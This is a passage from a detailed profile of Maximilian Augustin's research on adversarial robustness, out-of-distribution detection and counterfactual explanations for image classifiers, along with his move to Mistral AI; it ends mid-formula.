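# Maximilian Augustin: Research in Matthias Hein's Tübingen Machine Learning Group

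## Education, the Tübingen years and the move to Mistral AI

Maximilian Augustin is a machine learning researcher specializing in computer vision. Augustin worked in Matthias Hein's machine learning group at the University of Tübingen, in southern Germany, until 2025. The university's alumni page for the group lists Augustin's current employer as Mistral AI, a French company that develops large AI models.

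Most of Augustin's published work concerns image classifiers, which are models that assign an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". A classifier computes a probability for each class, and the highest is its confidence. Confidence often fails to drop when the answer is unreliable, which limits its use as a warning sign. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier's decision changes although the true class does not. The change can be too small for a person to see. Classifiers can also fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which belong to none of the classes they learned to recognise. A classifier trained only on animals must still assign a photograph of a truck to one of its animal classes, and may do so with high confidence.

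The Tübingen papers start from these two failures. RATIO, a training method from 2020, addresses both at once. From 2022 the work turned to using generated images to explain what classifiers respond to, and by 2025 it had reached vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text.

No public source gives Augustin's degrees, place of study or starting date in Tübingen, and no doctoral thesis is known. The university's alumni page lists Augustin under "Researchers" without a title, so it is unclear from the entry whether Augustin finished a doctorate. The same page names the group's former bachelor's and master's students, and Augustin is not among them, so any earlier degree probably came from work outside the group.

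### Early papers from Saarbrücken

The first publications come from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, by Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017), lists a "Max Augustin" at that institute as the second of four authors. The paper, first titled *Whitening Black-Box Neural Networks*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018. The preprint of *MLCapsule*, by Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues (2018), gives the same name and institute, and the workshop version, by Hanzlik, Zhang and colleagues (2021), gives the name in full as "Maximilian Augustin".

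This author is very likely the Tübingen researcher, although no public statement confirms it. The name and field match, and there was contact between the two places. Bernt Schiele, a co-author of the 2017 paper, and Hein jointly supervised another member of Hein's group. Neither paper states whether Augustin was a student or an employee in Saarbrücken.

In this literature, a black box is a model that outsiders can query but not inspect. A company that sells access to a classifier usually keeps its architecture, training procedure and training data secret, and Oh and colleagues asked how much of this information can be inferred from the classifier's outputs. They treated this as an ordinary learning problem, with whole classifiers as the examples instead of images. They trained 10,000 small networks to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection, varying the design, the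 optimisation procedure and the portion of the data used. They discarded the networks with less than 98% validation accuracy and combined some of the rest into ensembles, which gave them 11,282 models. Each model has 12 known attributes, such as the number of layers or the batch size (how many images the network processes per training step).

On 5,000 of these models they trained a "metamodel", a classifier of classifiers. Its input is a network's answers to *n* query images, and its output is a prediction for all 12 attributes. Training minimises

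$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\sum_{a=1}^{12}\log p_\theta\big(y_{j,a}\;\big|\;f_j(q_1),\dots,f_j(q_n)\big)$$

where $f_j$ is the $j$-th of the $N = 5{,}000$ training networks, $q_1,\dots,q_n$ are the query images, $y_{j,a}$ is the true value of attribute $a$ for that network, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the metamodel, with weights $\theta$, gives to that value. The sum grows as the predicted probabilities of the true values fall. In the simplest version the queries are ordinary digit images. In the strongest, the researchers also optimised the query images themselves, so that the answers would carry as much information about the network as possible.

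On 1,000 networks not used to train it, the metamodel averaged 73.4% accuracy with 100 ordinary queries and 80.1% with 100 optimised queries, compared with 34.9% for guessing. With optimised queries, it detected max-pooling, a common way of shrinking an image between layers, with 99.5% accuracy. Batch size was much harder to predict, at 54.3% accuracy compared with 33.3% for guessing.

When the black box returned only the most likely digit instead of all ten probabilities, accuracy with ordinary queries fell to 39.5%, barely above chance. Hiding the probabilities is only a partial defence, because a single image optimised for one attribute still gave 52.7% on average from the top digit alone. The main result of 80.1% was also obtained under favourable conditions, since the test networks came from the same pool as the training networks, and digit classifiers are much smaller than commercial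 systems. The researchers chose digit classifiers because each one takes about five minutes to train.

The hidden details are useful to an attacker. Adversarial examples made on one network often fool another, and Oh and colleagues found that this works better within one family of architectures than across families. An attacker who learns the target's family can therefore build the examples on a similar network and expect more of them to succeed.

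*MLCapsule* addresses the same conflict from the provider's side. If a model runs on the provider's server, users have to send in their data, which may be sensitive. If it runs on the user's computer, the provider loses control of it and can no longer charge per query. Hanzlik and colleagues proposed running it on the user's computer inside an enclave, a protected region of the processor that other programs cannot read or alter. The provider sends the model's weights encrypted, and special network layers decrypt them and compute the prediction inside the enclave.

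MLCapsule's formal security claim is that any attack a user can mount would also work through queries to an ordinary server. Query attacks, including the kind that Oh and colleagues had built, are still possible, so the enclave also runs defences against reverse engineering, model stealing and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). The prototype used Intel's SGX enclaves, but the paper warns against using that generation of SGX in practice because other researchers had published an attack that compromised the whole system.

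### Hein's group in Tübingen

Augustin was publishing from Tübingen by 2020, the year RATIO appeared. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (Augustin and Hein, 2020), from December of that year, lists the University of Tübingen as both authors' affiliation. The papers of 2024 and 2025 also list the Tübingen AI Center, to which Hein belongs.

Hein is Bosch endowed Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Tübingen and coordinates its international master's programme in the subject. The university describes Hein's main interests as making machine learning systems "robust, safe and explainable" and giving the field, especially deep learning, a theoretical foundation. On the university's website, the group states that its mission is "truly trustworthy" machine learning, meaning models that withstand adversarial attack, correctly specify their own domain and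 uncertainty, and are interpretable. Augustin's papers from these years follow these aims closely, so it is hard to separate a personal research agenda from the group's.

The group also helps maintain RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks models by their resistance to adversarial examples. This resistance is hard to measure because a classifier can seem robust only because the attack used to test it was weak or badly tuned. To address this, the group developed Auto-Attack, which combines several attacks that need no manual tuning, so that different teams can test their models in the same way.

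Some of the group's funders have an interest in AI safety. The university's page lists support from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, and a project on safe machine learning in healthcare funded by the Carl Zeiss Foundation. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, lists Hein under a programme called "Science of Trustworthy AI", or "AI Safety Science" in another version of the listing. These funders apparently count the study of robust classifiers as safety research. The listings don't show which grants, if any, paid for Augustin's work.

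Hein is a co-author of all of Augustin's papers from the group. The other regular collaborators were:

- Alexander Meinke, who wrote the RATIO paper with Augustin and Hein and joined them again in 2022 for a comparison of methods that detect OOD inputs. Meinke left the group in 2023 and is now at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.
- Julian Bitterwolf, first author of that 2022 comparison. Bitterwolf left in 2024, and the University of Tübingen describes the next step only as "in stealth mode", the usual phrase for a company that has not yet gone public with its plans.
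- Francesco Croce, co-author of two papers from 2022 on visual counterfactual explanations, which are altered images that show what would have to change for a classifier to choose another class. Croce's own subject was attack and defence, as the title of the doctoral thesis indicates: Croce (2023), in *Evaluating and improving the robustness of image classifiers against adversarial attacks*. Croce is now an assistant professor at Aalto University and a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Finland.
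- Valentyn Boreiko, who worked on the same two papers and on a 2023 study of spurious features, meaning image features that a classifier uses as evidence for a class although they are not part of the object. The university's alumni page gives no later post for Boreiko.
- Yannic Neuhaus, first author of the spurious-feature study and Augustin's closest collaborator in the last Tübingen years. Neuhaus came to the group as a master's student, stayed for a doctoral position, and wrote the papers of 2024 and 2025 with Augustin and Hein.

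### The internship at Meta

*PETAH* (2024), a paper on efficiency, stands apart from the group's programme. It came out of an internship at Meta Reality Labs, the part of Meta that develops virtual and augmented reality.

A small device that performs several vision tasks, such as naming the objects in a picture and tracing their outlines, needs a lot of memory to store a full network for each task. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning reduces the memory needed by keeping one shared network fixed and training only a small set of extra weights per task. Researchers had developed these methods mainly for transformers, whose attention layers relate every part of an image to every other part. Devices with little computing power often run hybrid networks instead, which combine attention layers with convolutional layers. Convolutional layers process small neighbourhoods of the image and need less computation.

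The method in *PETAH* adapts the convolutional layers along with the attention layers. It clearly beat the existing fine-tuning methods on hybrid networks, and the adapted hybrids could outperform pure vision transformers of similar size with less computation. More surprisingly, on networks from which the researchers had already pruned many weights to save space, the method did better than retraining the whole network and recovered part of the accuracy lost to pruning. The gains carried over to object detection and to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel.

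It is less clear how far this extends to other hybrids. Most of the analysis used a single family of networks, EfficientFormer, and adapting the method to another family takes manual configuration. The paper suggests an automatic search for the best variant as the next step.

### Mistral AI

Judging by publication dates, Augustin seems to have moved to Mistral in the first half of 2025. The preprint of DASH, the paper on VLMs, came out in March with a Tübingen address, and his name appeared in a Mistral report in June.

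Mistral AI says its mission is to make "frontier AI open to all". It sells to enterprises and governments, and its stated markets include finance, manufacturing, defence, energy and the public sector. Its technical reports end with long lists of "Core contributors" and "Contributors", and the 2025 reports all list Augustin under "Contributors".

That first report, *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), covers the company's first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. The developers trained them with reinforcement learning on text problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. In one analysis, the average reward rose by roughly the same amount each time the output length doubled.

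The team also tried giving partial credit to programs that passed only some of their tests. Training went faster, but the final score on a programming benchmark was 2% lower, so they kept the all-or-nothing reward. The training problems contained no images, but the model also improved at questions about images. Its accuracy on MMMU-Pro-Vision, a test that presents its questions as pictures, rose by 12 points to 52.1%. This result is the closest to Augustin's earlier field, but the report does not connect him with it. The report lists 19 people as core contributors and about 80 as contributors.

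In the next report, *Voxtral*, Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2025) presented two models that accept speech as well as text, and released their weights for anyone to download. The most instructive experiment varied the mix of two training data formats. In one format, the text repeats what the speaker has just said, and in the other it continues from there. A model trained only on the repeating format transcribed well but scored almost nothing on spoken questions. A model trained only on the continuing format answered questions well but got nearly 60% of words wrong in transcription. An equal mix came close to the better result on both tasks.

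Augustin contributed to several Mistral papers in 2026, beginning with the report on the Ministral 3 models in January. In *Voxtral Realtime*, Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2026) described a model that transcribes speech while the speaker is still talking. With a delay of 480 milliseconds, it got 8.47% of words wrong on short English recordings, against 8.39% for OpenAI's Whisper, which processes the recording after it has ended. In *Voxtral TTS*, published a month later, Liu, Tacnet and colleagues (2026) described a model that turns text into speech and can imitate a voice from three seconds of audio. In a comparison of cloned voices, human listeners preferred it to a competing product from ElevenLabs 68.4% of the time. Augustin also contributed to *Robostral Navigate*, by Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), from July, and to *Timestral*, by Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues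 (2026), from October, which is the most recent record of Augustin at the company.

These long contributor lists are good evidence that Augustin works at Mistral, but they don't include individual roles, and he has published no separate account of his work there. A Yannic Neuhaus is also listed as a contributor to both *Voxtral Realtime* and *Voxtral TTS*, so Augustin's Tübingen collaborator of that name has probably moved to Mistral too, although no public statement confirms it.

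Augustin has no known talk, interview or post on AI alignment, AI risk or governance.

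## Training classifiers to resist attacks and recognise unfamiliar images

### RATIO

Before 2020, researchers mostly treated adversarial examples and overconfidence on OOD inputs as separate problems. The standard remedy for adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which an attack searches for the worst small change to each training image and the network learns to classify the changed image correctly. A common remedy for overconfidence is outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network is also trained to give every class the same probability on a large collection of unrelated images. This works well on ordinary OOD images, but an attacker can slightly alter an OOD image to make the network confident again. ACET, a 2019 method by Hein and two colleagues, counters this by attacking the OOD images during training too.

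Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, joined adversarial training and ACET in one objective. They called it RATIO, for "Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution", and presented it at the computer vision conference ECCV. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon_{\text{in}}}L\big(e_{y_i},\,p_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon_{\text{out}}}L\big(u,\,p_\theta(z_j+\delta)\big)$$

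where $L$ is the cross-entropy between a target $q$ and a prediction $p$ over $K$ classes:

$$L(q,p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k\log p_k$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the training images with labels $y_i$, and $z_1,\dots,z_m$ are OOD images. The vector $p_\theta(x)$ holds the class probabilities that the network with weights $\theta$ gives to image $x$. The target $e_{y_i}$ puts probability 1 on the true class, and $u$ puts $1/K$ on every class. The attacker changes an image by $\delta$, whose size $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The budgets $\varepsilon_{\text{in}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{out}}$ limit that size, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the OOD images.

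With a uniform target over ten classes, the loss is lowest, at $-\log 0.1 = 2.30$, when the network gives each class a probability of 0.1. If it gives 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the other nine, the loss is $-\frac{1}{10}(\log 0.91 + 9\log 0.01) = 4.15$. An attacker who maximises this loss therefore pushes the network towards confidence in some class, and training pushes it back towards equal probabilities.

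Augustin and colleagues found that training on OOD images can improve accuracy on ordinary images, even though it uses some of the network's capacity on pictures it will never need to classify. On OOD images the network learns that small patterns should not change its confidence, and this carries over to the images it has to classify. The targets differ for the two kinds of image, but in both cases the network has to keep its output constant within the budget. The OOD images therefore act as extra training data for robustness, which is useful because adversarial training is prone to overfitting.

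Evidence from outside the group supports this. In *Applications of Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Szeged in Hungary, Megyeri (2023) trained networks of several designs with and without attacked OOD images. With natural images as the OOD set and the uniform target, robust accuracy (the share of test images still classified correctly under attack) rose for every design. It changed little on the simpler MNIST digits.

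The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as "frog" and "truck". Robust accuracy was measured against attacks with a budget of 0.5, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Each image has 3,072 values, so spreading the whole budget evenly would change each by less than 0.01. The attacks came from the group's Auto-Attack, which includes some that use the network's weights and others that only query it.

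A network with plain training classified 96.2% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.5 gave 90.8% on unaltered images and 70.4% under attack. RATIO, with a training budget of only 0.25 on ordinary images, reached 93.5% on unaltered images and 70.5% under attack. It therefore matched the robustness of adversarial training and recovered half of the lost accuracy.

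For OOD detection, the researchers reported the AUC, the probability that a random in-distribution image gets higher confidence than a random OOD image. Guessing gives 50%. In the worst-case version, an attacker first alters the OOD image to raise its confidence. The researchers used a budget of 1.0 and Auto-PGD, an attack that raises the confidence in small steps and adjusts the step size automatically. Outlier exposure scored 8.7%, so the altered OOD images nearly always got higher confidence than in-distribution test images. Adversarial training at 0.5 scored 57.4%, and RATIO scored 84.3%.

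RATIO reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and fewer images of each, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81.5% with plain training to 74.4%. RATIO also offers no guarantee of robustness. Its robust accuracy is the share of images on which the tested attacks failed, so a better attack could lower it. Certified defences prove that no change within the size limit can alter the decision on a given image, but Augustin and colleagues left open how to get such proofs for RATIO.

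#### Later tests and the RobustBench leaderboard

Megyeri also tested two of the original RATIO networks, using a simpler attack than Auto-Attack. The network trained at 0.25 had 93.53% accuracy on unaltered images and 71.98% under attack, while the one trained at 0.5 had 91.08% and 74.87%. The first network's figures are close to the published ones, with slightly higher accuracy under attack, as expected with a weaker attack.

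The thesis is less favourable on OOD detection. With attacks on the OOD images alone, the AUC was about 83% for both networks, again near the original result. When Megyeri also let the attacker lower the confidence of the in-distribution images, the AUC dropped to 69% and 71%. The original evaluation had not included this threat, which is realistic because someone might want a system to reject a legitimate input.

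Part of this loss came from the score used to detect OOD images. RATIO's training pushes OOD predictions towards the uniform distribution, but the original evaluation used only the highest class probability. When Megyeri measured the distance from the uniform distribution instead, the AUC under the double attack rose by about four points for both networks, without retraining.

The accuracy figures are now out of date, as the RobustBench leaderboard shows. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues restrict the leaderboard to networks that attacks can test fairly. A network must have usable gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation when it makes a prediction, because defences that break these rules often only make the attacker's search harder. For CIFAR-10 with the budget of 0.5, the top entry in their list of downloadable models has 84.97% robust accuracy and 95.54%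 accuracy on unaltered images. Its robust accuracy is over 14 points higher than that of the RATIO network trained at 0.25, and its accuracy on unaltered images is close to that of a plainly trained network.

The top entry comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). Its networks train on images from a diffusion model, which generates each image by removing noise in many small steps. They need no outside dataset, whereas RATIO relied on millions of unrelated photographs. The same approach also leads the RobustBench leaderboard for the other common threat model, in which the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The top network there used 300 million synthetic images and has 73.71% robust accuracy. These networks are also much larger than RATIO's, so better data explains only part of the gap. The leaderboard doesn't measure worst-case OOD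 detection, so it offers no comparison for the other half of RATIO's results.

### Out-distribution aware self-training

RATIO used unrelated images only to teach the network what to reject. At the end of 2020, Augustin and Hein asked whether a large unlabelled collection could also supply new examples of the classes.

The usual technique is self-training. A "teacher" network labels the unlabelled images, and a "student" network trains on the original images plus those that the teacher labelled with high confidence. The student then becomes the next teacher. Most earlier work assumed that the unlabelled images belong to the right classes. Augustin and Hein used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection with about 100 images unrelated to CIFAR-10 for each one that fits. An overconfident teacher labels many of the unrelated images with high confidence, and the mistakes carry over to each new student.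 In their experiments, networks trained with ordinary self-training classified human faces as dogs and portraits as horses. On CIFAR-100, they classified cooked food as crabs, probably because some of the training pictures of crabs contain plates.

Their own method works as follows:

1. The base model trains on the labelled images and, as in outlier exposure, learns the uniform distribution on all the unlabelled ones.
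2. This makes the model too cautious about its own classes. A calibration step rescales its outputs so that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.
3. The calibrated model assigns a probability for each class to every unlabelled image. These probabilities are the pseudo-labels.
4. For each class, the method sets a confidence threshold from two validation sets. At most 0.2% of unrelated images may pass it, and at least 99.8% of the in-distribution images that pass must belong to the class. The method accepts the most confident images above the threshold, up to a limit of 25,000 per class in the first round.
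5. The remaining images stay in training with damped labels, which are the average of the teacher's prediction and the uniform distribution. With ten classes, a prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.5.
6. A new model trains on the labelled images, the accepted images and the damped ones, and the process returns to the calibration step. The limit rises to 50,000 and then 75,000 images per class.

The base model seems to defeat the purpose, because it learns to be unsure about the very images that the method wants to find. Augustin and Hein showed that in theory this does no lasting harm. They analysed a simplified version without selection or damping, in which each student learns the teacher's pseudo-labels on all unlabelled images. With unlimited data and perfect training, the prediction of model $t$ (the base model is $t=0$) is

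$$\hat p_t(k\mid x)=p_{\text{in}}(k\mid x)+\left(\frac{p_{\text{all}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{all}}(x)}\right)^{t+1}\left(\frac1K-p_{\text{in}}(k\mid x)\right)$$

where $p_{\text{in}}(k\mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ for image $x$, and $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{all}}(x)$ are the densities of the labelled and unlabelled data at $x$, which measure how common such an image is in each.

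Suppose there are ten classes, the true probability is 0.9, and the in-distribution density is four times that of the unlabelled data. The fraction in brackets is then 1/5. The base model predicts $0.9-0.2\times0.8=0.74$, the next model $0.9-0.04\times0.8=0.868$, and the one after that 0.894, so repetition brings the prediction closer to the true probability. For an unrelated image, the in-distribution density is zero, so the fraction is 1 and the prediction stays at 0.1 however many times the process is repeated.

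The recovery can be slow. If the unlabelled density is nine times the in-distribution density, the third model still predicts only 0.32. The formula also leaves out the overconfidence of real networks far from their training data, which the damped labels are meant to prevent.

On CIFAR-10, test error with ResNet50, a widely used network design, fell from 3.19% for the base model to 2.15%, 2.01% and 1.88% over three rounds. Augustin and Hein believed this was the best result for that design at the time. With ordinary self-training, the error started at 3.89%, fell to 3.14% after one round and then rose to 3.54%.

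Test error alone did not show how badly ordinary self-training had gone wrong. Its final model made modestly fewer errors than its base model, despite having learned from many wrong images, but its AUC for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images fell from 92.7% to 75.9%. The new method's AUC stayed at about 99%.

Gains were smaller with PyramidNet272, a larger and more accurate network. The new method's lowest error was 1.31%, compared with 1.51% for the same network with ordinary supervised training. In another test, Augustin and Hein hid 521,000 photographs of house numbers among the 80 million images, and the method recovered about 502,000 of them.

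The choice of unlabelled data probably helped. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the collection contains many more pictures of the same classes in the same style. Augustin and Hein removed about 190,000 images, mainly copies and near-copies of CIFAR images, to keep the test fair. They did not show that an unlabelled collection from a different source would help as much.

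A more serious problem was that the collection contained offensive images. Its creators withdrew it in 2020 after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane pointed this out. Augustin and Hein wrote that they respected the decision but continued for two reasons. Their method aims to stop images unrelated to the task from affecting what the network learns about each class, and it ignores the collection's labels, which could perpetuate harmful stereotypes. The second reason is sound, but the first is weaker because rejected images stay in training with damped labels and still influence the network's weights.

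### What OOD detection methods have in common

By 2022 there were many methods for OOD detection, most of them published with results showing that they outperformed rival methods. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, published at the machine learning conference ICML, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) asked whether the methods that train on OOD images really differ. Augustin was the third of four authors. By then the group had switched to OpenImages, a different collection of photographs, for training in its main experiments. It still used Tiny Images for testing, and for training in additional experiments to allow comparison with earlier work.

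A detection method gives each image a score, and the user rejects images that score too low. Bitterwolf and colleagues call two scores equivalent if one is a strictly increasing function of the other, because both then rank all images in the same order and have the same AUC on any data. They then worked out the score that each method would produce with unlimited data and perfect training.

The simplest method is a binary discriminator, a network that learns to tell in-distribution images from OOD images. Its ideal output is the probability that image $x$ is in-distribution:

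$$p(i\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid i)\,p(i)}{p(x\mid i)\,p(i)+p(x\mid o)\,p(o)}$$

where $p(x\mid i)$ and $p(x\mid o)$ are the densities of in-distribution and OOD images, and $p(i)$ and $p(o)$ are the overall shares of each. If the OOD images in use come from the same source as those in training, no score can do better.

Several more elaborate methods estimate the same quantity. Energy-based detection computes a score from the network's raw outputs before they become probabilities, and with perfect training that score is a linear function of $p(i\mid x)$. The likelihood-ratio method trains one image model on in-distribution data and another on altered data, then compares the densities they assign, which is equivalent to using a discriminator between the two datasets.

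Plain density estimation, which scores an image by $p(x\mid i)$ alone, is equivalent to using a discriminator to separate in-distribution images from uniform noise. This helps explain why it works poorly, since a network can tell photographs of animals from random static without learning anything that would help it tell them from photographs of trucks.

Methods that also use class labels can bring in a further quantity, $p(y\mid x,i)$, the probability of class $y$ given that the image is in-distribution. The paper derives three scores:

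$$s_1(x)=p(i\mid x)$$

$$s_2(x)=p(i\mid x)\,\max_y p(y\mid x,i)$$

$$s_3(x)=p(i\mid x)\left[\max_y p(y\mid x,i)-\frac1K\right]+\frac1K$$

A classifier with an extra "background" class for OOD images can score images by either $s_1$, which is one minus the probability of the background class, or $s_2$, the highest probability among the ordinary classes. Outlier exposure implicitly uses $s_3$, and its ideal prediction is the same mixture of true class probabilities and uniform distribution as the base model's in Augustin and Hein's self-training. With $p(i\mid x)=0.8$ and a top class probability of 0.9, $s_3$ is again 0.74.

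The formulas for $s_2$ and $s_3$ are similar but can rank images differently. For example, with ten classes, suppose image A has $p(i\mid x)=0.9$ and a top class probability of 0.5, while image B has $p(i\mid x)=0.55$ and a top class probability of 0.8. Image A scores higher on $s_2$ (0.45 against 0.44) but lower on $s_3$ (0.46 against 0.485), because subtracting $1/K$ gives the classifier more weight. If all classes are equally probable for an image, the bracket in $s_3$ is zero and the score is $1/K$, whatever the value of $p(i\mid x)$.

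These results apply to perfect training, but real networks may be far from it. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained the methods with the same network design, OOD images and data augmentation, and nearly always the same schedule. They measured the false positive rate, the share of OOD images that a method accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of in-distribution images. The table gives the average over seven kinds of OOD test data for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100. None of this OOD test data came from the collection used in training.

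| Method | Score | False positives, CIFAR-10 | False positives, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | confidence | 53.0% | 67.6% |
| Energy-based detection | $s_1$ | 18.6% | 35.9% |
| Discriminator sharing a network with a classifier | $s_1$ | 19.6% | 31.9% |
| The same discriminator and classifier combined | $s_2$ | 16.0% | 33.0% |
| Background class | $s_1$ | 18.8% | 31.1% |
| Background class | $s_2$ | 16.5% | 33.3% |
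| Outlier exposure | $s_3$ | 15.2% | 35.0% |

Every method that trained on OOD images did far better than the plain classifier, and the differences among them were small. Their ranking also changed between datasets, with outlier exposure the best on CIFAR-10 but the second worst on CIFAR-100. Much of the reported progress between such methods may therefore have come from differences in training data and settings.

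Sharing one network between the discriminator and the classifier lowered the discriminator's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 23.5% to 19.6% and made the classifier slightly more accurate. The shared design can also learn from unlabelled in-distribution images, and it outperformed outlier exposure when only 10% of the training images had labels.

The methods perform much worse on images similar to the training data than the averages suggest. When CIFAR-100 images served as the OOD data for CIFAR-10, outlier exposure accepted 54% of them, compared with 60% for the plain classifier, and the shared discriminator alone accepted 78%. The averages are low mostly because of easier cases, such as noise and pictures of classrooms, on which many of the methods made no errors. The paper's example of a dangerous failure, a diagnostic system that confidently classifies a new disease as a known one,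 is closer to the hard case of similar images than to the easy ones.

The experiments also did not include attacks, so similar scores do not imply similar resistance to the attacks RATIO was built to withstand. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommended $s_2$, with either a background class or the shared design, as the safest option for a user who does not know what OOD images to expect. They left open whether $s_2$ is fundamentally worse than $s_3$ in some situations.

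## Explaining image classifiers with generated images

The RATIO paper, *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, also used robust classifiers to explain individual decisions. With a visual counterfactual explanation, a doctor could see how an X-ray would have to look for the diagnosis to change. Many other explanation methods instead highlight the parts of an image that influenced the classifier.

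Augustin, the first of the paper's three authors, defined the counterfactual of an image $x$ for a target class $t$ with Meinke and Hein as

$$x^{(t)}=\arg\max_{z\in[0,1]^d,\ \|z-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;p_\theta(t\mid z)$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values and $p_\theta(t\mid z)$ is the probability the classifier gives class $t$ for image $z$. Among all images within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, the counterfactual is the one for which the classifier gives the target class the highest probability.

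An attacker who wants the classifier to choose class $t$ solves the same problem, so the result can be either an explanation or an adversarial example, depending on the classifier. An ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns spread over many pixels, and tiny changes to them can shift its confidence from one class to another. The search finds these changes first and returns the original image with a little noise added. Adversarial training makes the output nearly constant under small changes to the image. The search can then raise the confidence only through larger, coordinated changes, which tend to create features of the target class.

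On CIFAR-10, RATIO's counterfactuals showed pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer. These features appeared at a distance of about 1.0, twice the maximum distance allowed for attacks in the robustness tests. Plain adversarial training gave similar pictures when the search started from a CIFAR-10 image. When it started from an unrelated image, the adversarially trained network became highly confident before any clear class features appeared, but RATIO mostly did not. Measurements of average confidence around unrelated images also showed overconfidence in all the tested methods except RATIO and ACET. The evidence for the class features consists of example pictures. On larger photographs, the features were often misaligned, which made the images easy to recognise as synthetic.

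### Sparse changes

The next paper, *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), moved to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. RATIO's definition caused a new problem there, because the search altered the whole picture, including background unrelated to the object. Augustin was the second of five authors.

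They traced the problem to the distance measure. The $l_p$ distance between two images is

$$\|x-z\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}|x_i-z_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and RATIO uses $p=2$. Suppose one edit changes a single pixel value by 1 and another changes 100 values by 0.1 each. With $p=2$ both edits have size 1, so the search has no reason to concentrate its changes. With $p=1$ the spread-out edit has size 10, and the search prefers to push a few pixels to extreme colours, which leaves visible specks. Boreiko and colleagues chose $p=1.5$ as a compromise. The spread-out edit then has size 2.15, which favours concentrated changes less strongly.

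This choice required a new optimiser. The usual attack takes a step and then moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget, but no efficient way to find that point is known for $p=1.5$. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm avoids this step. In each round it finds the allowed image $s$ that lies furthest in the direction of the gradient, then moves part of the way there:

$$x_{\text{new}}=(1-\gamma)\,x+\gamma\,s$$

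Since $x$ and $s$ are both within the budget, every point between them is too. The group's version, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, adjusts the step size $\gamma$ during the search and needs no manual tuning.

In a user study, 18 machine learning researchers judged counterfactuals for 94 cases. They found 38.2% of the new $p=1.5$ counterfactuals realistic, compared with 33.8% for $p=2$ and 23.5% for $p=1$. They judged 49.1% to be subtle but understandable, compared with 41.5% for $p=2$ and 34.7% for $p=1$. Both advantages over $p=2$ were statistically significant. The shares judged to show meaningful features of the target class were practically equal for $p=1.5$ and $p=2$, at 63.1% and 64.0%.

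The counterfactuals also exposed errors in what the classifier had learned. Text-like marks kept appearing when the target class was "granny smith", a type of apple. Boreiko and colleagues checked the class's 1,300 training images and found watermarks on 90, of which 53 came from the picture agency iStockphoto. They then added the iStockphoto watermark to the test images, and the share of an ordinary ResNet50's "granny smith" predictions that were correct fell from 90.3% to 53.2%. This confirmed the error without generated images and on a different network from the one that had produced the counterfactuals.

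*FiRe* (2026) still treats the method as a distinct option for making localised changes without running an image generator.

### Diffusion counterfactuals and the cone projection

The sparse method works only on robust classifiers, which are much less accurate than ordinary ones. The robust network in that paper classified 57.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary ResNet50. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues wanted to explain the accurate classifiers that people would use. Augustin and Boreiko share first authorship of the paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

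Their method, DVCE, edits the photograph with a diffusion model:

1. It adds noise to the photograph, up to the halfway point of the model's 200 steps. Much of the layout survives.
2. At each denoising step, it estimates what the finished image would look like and passes this estimate to the classifier.
3. It computes one gradient that raises the probability of the target class and another that lowers the $l_1$ distance to the original photograph.
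4. It rescales both gradients to length 1, combines them with fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.15, and shifts the denoising step in that direction.

Because of the rescaling, the same weights work across images and classifiers. Without it, the user would have to tune them for each picture.

With an ordinary classifier, this procedure barely changed the photograph and produced something close to an adversarial example. Augustin and colleagues therefore brought in a second, robust classifier. The gradient $v$ of the explained classifier sets the axis of a cone with a half-angle $\alpha$ of 30°. The method projects the robust classifier's gradient $w$ onto this cone:

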